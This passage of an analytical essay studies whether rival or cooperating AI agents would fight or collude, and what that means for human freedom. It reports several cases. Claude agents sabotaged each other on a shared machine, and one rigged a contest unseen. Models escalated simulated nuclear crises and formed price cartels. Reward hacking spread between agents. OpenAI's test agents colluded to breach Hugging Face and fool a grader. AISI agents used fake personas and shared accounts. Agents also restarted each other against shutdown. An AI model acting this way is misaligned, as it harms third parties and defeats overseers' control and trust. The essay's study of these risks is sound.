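An agent that has found a route into a rival's computers would face an extreme form of the same difficulty, because the rival could block that route as soon as it saw proof that the route existed.

States also sometimes fight over minor things to build a reputation. A government may accept a damaging war because conceding would show other governments that it gives in under pressure. An agent with many rivals would have more onlookers to impress than an agent with one.

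In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects both sides to be unusually bad at estimating who would win, because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and developers can't read a trained system's plans. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A post about states racing to build superintelligence, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, adds that satellites can show how big a country's data centres are, but not what is running inside them.

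Some of these problems would probably be smaller between two AIs. Rivals trained in similar ways may at least interpret the same evidence alike. Goldstein suggests designing AIs to reason more like people for a similar reason. But he also suggests giving AIs very different designs, to make it harder for them to unite against humanity. If the AIs fought one another, those differences could make them more likely to misjudge their chances.

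Agents also differ in how well they catch liars. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scouts, one of which regularly lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Checking a rival's claims about its own strength would be harder, because there may be no other source to compare them with.

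### Promises that a stronger agent could break

Two sides may agree about their chances and still fight because one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose B learns that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps because A is about to finish a better model. After that, A could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so B could expect at most 20 from a deal. B can expect 30 from fighting today, so it will fight now unless A can bind itself to leave B more than 30 later.

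A would make a binding promise to leave B 35 if it could, because that would give A 65, while a fight today would give it only 50. But B knows that nothing stops A from demanding more once A is stronger.

With these costs, B attacks if A's future chance of winning will be above 0.8, because A would then no longer accept a settlement that leaves B 30. That means a rise of more than 20 percentage points in A's chance, which is the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize. A smaller rise could be enough if B expected A to bargain hard.

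Fearon calls the result preventive war and thinks it is more common than war caused by the advantage of striking first. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Rapid progress in AI could make such situations frequent. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger as developers add data and computing power, to gain some abilities suddenly, and perhaps to improve themselves. He notes that two sides may be able to adjust to a gradual shift through a series of bargains, but a sudden jump gives them no time. The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project's story also force a crisis because they fear a rival's growth.

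Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. If an AI accepted an off switch in return for more computing time, whoever held the switch could demand the computing time back. Goldstein thinks a right to self-improvement would be just as hard to bargain over, because even a limited right would make the AI stronger in the next negotiation. He compares this to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground would have given either side a decisive advantage.

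A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In the computing-power example, suppose that attacking first adds 15 percentage points to either side's chance of winning. A then expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, and B expects 55 − 10 = 45. For both to prefer peace, their shares would have to total at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide.

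Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large between states. He thinks it usually just leaves less room for a deal, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. The advantage could be larger between agents on a shared computer, where the first to lock the other out may win immediately.

Companies that use agents already have courts to enforce their contracts. If a supplier's agent breaks a contract, the customer can sue the supplier. The two companies can also leave a deposit with a bank until the goods arrive. Commitment problems should therefore do the least damage in ordinary trade and the most between states or between agents that no court can reach.

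AI could also make promises easier to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests using AI to detect whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign, and building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Such an AI would hold its country to that commitment even after the balance of power changed, provided other countries could check how it worked and nobody could quietly retrain it. The post also warns that openness can backfire, because a government that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more willing to attack.

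Goldstein would rather make the shifts smaller by capping how fast AI capabilities grow. He also favours more trade between people and AIs, so that both would lose more from a war.

### Stakes that two sides cannot split

Fearon accepts that some prizes are hard to divide, but thinks this rarely explains a war. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, followed a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could take. But rivals can usually settle such disputes through payments, concessions on other issues or lotteries. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts instead of fighting over them. When states can't find such a solution, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle.

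An agent's instructions could be a similar obstacle. If two companies want the same warehouse, the one that values it less might accept $50,000 to withdraw. But if that company has told its agent only to get the warehouse, the agent may treat the money as irrelevant and keep bidding. Narrow instructions can thus make a prize indivisible for the agents when it isn't for the people they work for.

Goldstein's list of causes instead includes the worry that AIs and people would lack focal points, the obvious stopping places that help enemies keep a war small. China and the United States, for example, kept their fighting in the 1950s to Korea. Coastlines and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons have also served as limits. Such limits hold best when both sides have the same things to lose, so that each spares the other's cities to protect its own.

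An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. Two rival AIs would still have similar things to protect, and could agree not to attack each other's data centres. People would benefit from that agreement only by luck, for example if they lived next to a data centre. The AIs would have no reason to spare a hospital that belonged to neither of them.

### Three agents, one program

Anthropic's turf-war experiment, in which copies of a model sabotaged one another's work, is a fairly direct test of whether agents settle. The company based it on something it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, which was running on a computer they could all reach. One copy was told to use the programming language Go, another Rust and the third TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers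 did 120 runs for every model they tested.

All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and their sabotage grew more aggressive over time. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted malware that copied itself, some of which looked like another agent's work. Mythos Preview considered locking the other two out and weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

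Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the fight was still going on when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The 98% includes some runs in which one Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force faster, so they aren't simply more cooperative.

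Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then left apologies in the shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a program it had hidden.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. Rust won, and the losers accepted the result. Like the Mafia's lotteries, the contest gave the agents a way to award a prize they couldn't split. But it also let the agents decide among themselves which user got what they had asked for.

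The experiment mostly tested how agents handle a misunderstanding. No agent gained anything by hiding its instructions, so a few honest messages were often enough to end the fight. The agents could also appeal to people. A dispute would be harder to settle if the agents benefited from bluffing or their owners were in conflict.

Anthropic also made conflict more likely by giving the agents goals that they couldn't all achieve and enough access to lock one another out. In TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security executive Seemant Sehgal called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" under such conditions. Several of the specialists quoted there recommended giving each agent only the access it needs. Most of them work for security companies, which stand to gain from such advice, but the advice fits the evidence, because an agent can't win by disabling another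 agent's account if it lacks the access to do so.

Another specialist, Jacob Krell, said that a human programmer would have sent a message and waited, while the agents had no time to cool off. He also said the agents didn't report their sabotage afterwards. That can't be true of every run, because Anthropic describes agents that confessed and asked for help.

All the agents were Claude models, and each run used three copies of the same model. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* tested models from several developers in a setting where one AI coordinated the work of others. Four models from other developers threatened the existence of their subordinates in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Anthropic models did so in 1 of 60. A threat in a conversation is much less serious than sabotage, but the gap suggests that the results for Claude may not carry over to other developers' models,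 which might behave worse.

### A queue that agents flooded

Agents can ruin something they share without any hostility. In an example from Anthropic, agents with no way to coordinate flooded a job queue by writing small programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. Their 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs.

Each agent had a good reason to ask constantly. If all the others do, an agent that asks once a minute will almost never get a place. They would all have been better off asking less often, but Fearon's argument assumes that rivals can negotiate, and these agents couldn't.

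Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and motives. Charging for requests might work even if the agents never talk to each other. At one cent per request, getting a job accepted would have cost about $205 on average, so agents whose jobs were worth less than that would have had to stop flooding the system.

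If the queue had been for doctors' appointments, patients who phoned the clinic themselves would have had almost no chance.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Wargames test how models behave when the stakes are much higher. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, sometimes suddenly. The models in that study are long out of date.

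In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

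Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use, featured in 95% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

The models also gave each other good reason for distrust. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once the crisis grew serious, it usually went further than it had announced. In games about a rising and a declining power, the models often argued for acting before the balance of power changed, as Fearon's theory predicts. But at least one side had been told in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been following that hint.

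Deadlines strongly affected GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With one, it won six of eight, sometimes by launching a sudden nuclear attack near the end. A model gains little from protecting its reputation or keeping the peace when the game is about to end.

Playing against a copy of itself didn't reliably make a model more peaceful. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, while two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn. But the pairs played different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

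Critics have found weaknesses in the study. Payne included random accidents that could make a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen, but never less. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical blog post, points out that there were 46 such accidents and that they caused two of the three all-out wars. Payne also reports that accidents caused those two wars, and notes that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force both times. The accidents make the games look more violent than the models' choices were, but they don't explain why no model ever made a concession.

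The scoring may explain part of that. Every game had a winner, on points if necessary, so the models probably had little to gain from a compromise. Fearon's argument for peace depends on both sides being able to gain from a settlement, which is impossible in a contest that only one side can win.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide evidence about language models and very little about human leaders. This seriously limits the games' use for predicting crises between governments, but is a much smaller problem for predicting how AI agents would treat each other. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from the writing of strategists, who have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to back down or live with defeat. This explanation is plausible, though nobody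 has tested it by training a model on different texts.

Two later tests put models in simpler situations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Five models recommended a launch in nearly every version, even when their side was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs when its side was already winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese.

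Jensen and colleagues instead gave eight models 76 written crises and asked them to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in less than 2%. The models had no opponent to react to, so this study isn't a replication of Payne's.

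GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results could hardly be more different:

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent, one move with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, written crises | Under 2% of answers |

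The measures aren't quite comparable, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a question. Even so, GPT-5.2 clearly has no fixed tendency to launch or to hold back. It launched most readily when a launch carried no penalty or when it was about to lose for good. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected to win. He presented the decision as a move in a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

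"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists, which he expects to become more common. Their advice may also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and for about a quarter of the crises a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a rival with a copy of the same model could therefore mispredict its advice.

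## When agents work together against people's interests

Rival agents could harm people on a large scale by cooperating, even if they never fought. For example, if two supermarkets' agents stop competing for customers and agree on the price of bread, both supermarkets do better and shoppers do worse.

### What makes cooperation collusion

The supermarkets' agents are colluding because their cooperation harms people outside the group. Cooperation also counts as collusion if it defeats the purpose of keeping the agents separate. For example, students who compare answers during an exam make the marks worthless, even though their teacher would want them to have the same conversation during a group project.

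Nobody can recognise collusion from the messages alone. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and gave them a forum to share ideas and check one another's findings. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favours the group, which processed about four times as much text and could search code that Anthropic had not assigned to the separate agents. Still, this was useful cooperation, because Anthropic had asked for it.

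Agents that merely behave alike, such as the copies that happened to give their work the same name, aren't colluding either. Suppose a thousand landlords' agents run on one model and all raise rents by 8% on the same morning after reading the same inflation report. Tenants pay as much as they would to a cartel, but no agent is relying on the others to keep their rents high. Moving the landlords to different models would probably break up this pattern, but it would do less against a real agreement because agents on different models can make one too.

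### How sellers keep prices high

Economists often study price competition with a game named after Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two shops buy a product for 10 per unit. Each of 100 customers will buy one unit from the cheaper shop if the price is no more than 20. Prices are whole numbers, and shops with equal prices share the customers equally.

If both shops charge 20, each sells 50 and earns 500. A shop that drops its price to 19 gets all 100 customers and earns 900. Its rival can then charge 18, and so on, until both charge 11 and earn 50 each. Neither will go down to 10, because it would earn nothing.

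If the shops compete every week, undercutting looks less attractive. A shop that charges 19 gains 400 in the first week, but if its rival responds by permanently cutting its price to 11, the first shop loses 450 in every later week. Each shop therefore does better to keep charging 20 as long as it expects to continue competing, and the shops don't need to communicate to do this.

With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the profit from high prices and has more to gain by undercutting:

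| Sellers | Gain from undercutting once | Loss in each later round | Later rounds before the losses exceed the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 450 | 1 |
| 3 | 567 | 300 | 2 |
| 8 | 775 | 112.50 | 7 |

Anthropic ran a version of this game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate how the sellers would divide the market.

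When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public list of what everybody charged. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't say how high the prices were. In the example above, honest competitors also end up with equal prices, at 11, so matching is a sign of collusion only if prices stay well above the competitive level. The study of German filling stations is stronger evidence that programs can collude without exchanging messages, because it measured profit margins.

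Closing private channels would stop agents from making explicit deals, but it might not bring prices down. Hiding the public price list would make it harder for agents to match each other's prices, but customers need to see the list too.

The sellers in Anthropic's experiment were unusually similar, and sellers with different costs would find it harder to agree on a price. But telling an agent to maximise profit is an ordinary instruction, and models in Vending-Bench Arena also formed price cartels. A price cartel makes customers poorer but doesn't necessarily make them less free. Tenants would lose more if landlords' agents agreed on whom to refuse, because a rejected tenant would have nowhere else to go. Anthropic's experiment didn't test agreements of that kind.

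### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how this happens with reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test questions, and told them to stop and explain why if a task was impossible. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote a program that produced the wrong answer the test required.

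There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each one. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several of the experiments:

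| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No one else's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The record probably influenced agents by giving them a working method and by labeling it "accepted", which suggested that the method was allowed. That suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the record showed as rejected.

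Agents in a group can also start cheating without a bad example to follow. In the first round, 33% of agents in teams with an empty record cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

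Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

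It is less clear how long the effect lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, agents were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

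Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In the networks, these warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. But in a team experiment, 82% of agents ignored a warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The effect also varied greatly between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an old model, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a model can resist this kind of influence. Some other Claude models may not resist it, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

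All these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show whether agents would copy other kinds of misconduct, such as forging an invoice. The agents also gained nothing from one another's cheating, so this was more imitation than collusion. But the same model nearly always broke the rule when it worked with agents that cheated, though it had nearly always followed the rule when it worked alone.

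### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents copied one another's cheating and also organised it. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation.

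Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal service other agents used, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

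METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

One agent acted as a kind of manager, sending out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up further. The agents put specific agents in charge of shared files and gave one another a chance to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These arrangements didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, heard none and went ahead.

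Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and asked them to run experiments that would probably make them fail. One agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured keeping its promise.

The attack grew quickly on 11 July, and the agents eventually downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Many agents, including the main organisers, stopped running early the next day for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

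The agents were only trying to pass a test. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, though Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that they were stealing them. But the agents believed that a grader would read the records of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

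METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grading and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds also had a broader interest in gaining passwords or access to shared systems, which is a limited form of power-seeking. None of the motives on METR's list involved controlling an institution.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. But of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% took part. Some cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue, much as Vaid's agents cited a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack.

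METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR warns that Sol may have made the agents seem better organised and better intentioned than they were. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, although all the fakes METR found were small tests.

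The attack was clearly collusion, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents to measure what each could do alone. But all of them worked for the same company, and about 95% ran on the same unreleased model. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether agents working for rival companies would collude.

### Agents that shared fake accounts

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations in ways the exercise didn't call for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

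In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainers rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

The collusion in this case was fairly simple. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. AISI was supposed to assess each agent independently, so the collusion made its results harder to trust.

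Techdirt describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on their tasks together. They posed as one of the wiki's administrators by registering an almost identical-looking username.

### Rebellion or training

Several commentators disputed that these agents had rebelled. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of the Hugging Face attack, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had cheated but not gone rogue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Techdirt considers "rogue" misleading because it makes software sound human. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that the design of AISI's test created the conditions for misconduct by allowing internet access and relying on written instructions.

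OpenAI's findings support much of this. During training, its models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels instead, and training reinforced that as well. When such agents faced impossible tasks in July, they used much the same methods that had earned rewards in training.

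Poor supervision gave them time to do it. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) see the missed warnings as a sign that AI companies and governments are unprepared.

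OpenAI points out that the agents lacked the protections it uses in its products. In a later test, models given ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were up to 100 or more times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, though OpenAI has an interest in it. It also doesn't cover agents that a company uses internally with fewer protections.

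The sceptics are right that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, but Woodward's description is too generous. He spoke the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, five weeks before METR's report showed that each agent had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, and that agents had spent days looking for ways to hide that they had disobeyed.

Bad test design doesn't fully explain AISI's case either. Some agents had faulty instructions that led them to think the exercise had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

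Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers also doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. Stronger barriers would make an attack harder, but they wouldn't change what the models had learned from training. Developers can try to remove such habits once they find them, but they will probably keep training agents to cooperate because large tasks require it.

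### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Anderson argues that many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups. For example, a bank might use one agent to sort customers by postcode, another to estimate the risk of lending in each area and a third to set interest rates. Each agent could pass a fairness check on its own task, and the bank might still overcharge an ethnic minority.

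The same problem can affect people's ability to switch agents off. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible.

Suppose two agents order medicines for a hospital, and each restarts the other whenever it stops, because a stopped agent has usually crashed. Neither agent resists its own shutdown, but if a technician switches off either one, the other restarts it, so she has to stop both at the same moment. That is easy with two agents, but could be very hard with 2,000 agents spread across several companies.

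Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond's result shows that such groups are possible, but not how common they are. A rule against restarting an agent that a person has switched off would solve the problem in the hospital. But somebody would first have to notice the problem, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal it.

Groups can also be less capable than their members, which may make some kinds of collusion harder. In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on most of the models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents reached about 85%. This failure to pool information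 gives people some protection, but it may not last as models improve.

Developers still publish few tests of how their models behave in groups. In the reports that accompany new models, Anderson found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when tested by itself on Vaid's problems, so someone who ran only that test might have considered it fairly safe.

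Training agents to behave well in groups will involve compromises. OpenAI thinks training models to assist other agents is partly why they followed the group so readily in July. But Anderson warns that agents trained to resist pressure from others may become too attached to their current goals, and therefore harder for people to correct. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided both problems in Vaid's experiments by ignoring its teammate's cheat and reporting the faulty test.

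## What human freedom is and how rivalry between AIs could reduce it

The fourth premise is that conflict and collusion between AIs deprive people of freedom as well as money or convenience. This may be true of only some kinds of freedom.

### Four kinds of freedom

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* contains the best-known account of freedom as non-interference, which holds that people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they might want to do. A government that closes its borders makes people less free to travel, but a broken leg doesn't, because nobody else put the obstacle there. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a good deal of this freedom.

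In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree. Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit doesn't count them as domination if citizens can effectively challenge them.

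The economist Amartya Sen defines freedom as what people can actually do. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he points out that a rich person who fasts may eat as little as a starving person, but could choose to eat. On this view, freedom depends on income, health and public services as well as on whether other people interfere.

People can also be free as a group, by deciding together the rules they live under. In an 1819 lecture, the writer Benjamin Constant said that citizens of ancient republics debated war and peace in public and voted on their laws. He added that they had almost no protection from the group's decisions, so collective self-government can exist without much individual freedom.

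Suppose an AI protects a town from hackers, thieves and other AIs. It could lock any door or cut off anyone's electricity, and nobody can switch it off. But it has never interfered with anybody, and the town council still meets and votes.

| Kind of freedom | Are the townspeople free? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Yes, because the AI leaves everyone alone | A curfew |
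| Non-domination | No, because the AI could interfere whenever it liked | An off switch that the council controls |
| Real options | Probably, and perhaps more than before, because the streets are safe | The loss of jobs, schools or ways to leave |
| Collective self-government | Partly, because the council's votes take effect but it can't dismiss the AI | A binding vote on whether to keep the AI |

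Berlin and Pettit could accept the same facts about this town and still disagree about whether its people are free. Some of Pettit's critics, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Rivalry would make this dispute less important, because a protector that has been harmless for years may impose a curfew as soon as a rival attacks. The townspeople therefore probably face some real risk of interference.

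Pettit also holds that only an agent can dominate. The agent may be a group, such as a company, but not a mere system or network. Suppose a thousand landlords' agents in a city each reject the same woman for their own reasons. She has lost the option of living there, but none of the agents could have kept her out alone, so arguably nobody dominates her. If the agents had agreed to reject her, they would look much more like a single dominating party.

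The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people, summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. These roughly match three of the four kinds of freedom, but Bales defines domination more narrowly than Pettit does. Bales's definition would not cover the town, because the AI there never uses its power.

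A loss of freedom can also be temporary or permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Disempowered people might still be numerous and rich. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules.

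### Damage to systems people depend on

Agents that fight over a shared computer can break it for everyone else, as they did in Anthropic's turf-war experiment. If the broken computer belonged to a bank or an electricity grid, customers would lose options such as paying rent, buying a train ticket or heating their homes, even though no agent was trying to stop them.

Automated systems have already damaged a shared market by accident. In the Flash Crash of 2010, several prominent shares fell to as little as one cent, partly because of faulty algorithms (Eisenpress, *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, 2024). The crash cost investors money but reduced hardly anyone's freedom. Most prices recovered within the hour, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and within weeks US regulators had introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices moved too fast.

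The doubtful step is therefore the one from temporary to lasting damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way damage could become lasting. Many small disruptions gradually weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe, and no single agent is responsible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a similar scenario, in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic trouble and violations of rights slowly converge.

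In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Failures also lead people to repair and redesign what failed, as they did after the Flash Crash. For the damage to last, agents would have to break systems faster than people and their AIs could repair them. That is most plausible for equipment that is slow to replace, such as large power transformers, and least plausible for software with a recent backup.

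### Emergency surveillance and controls

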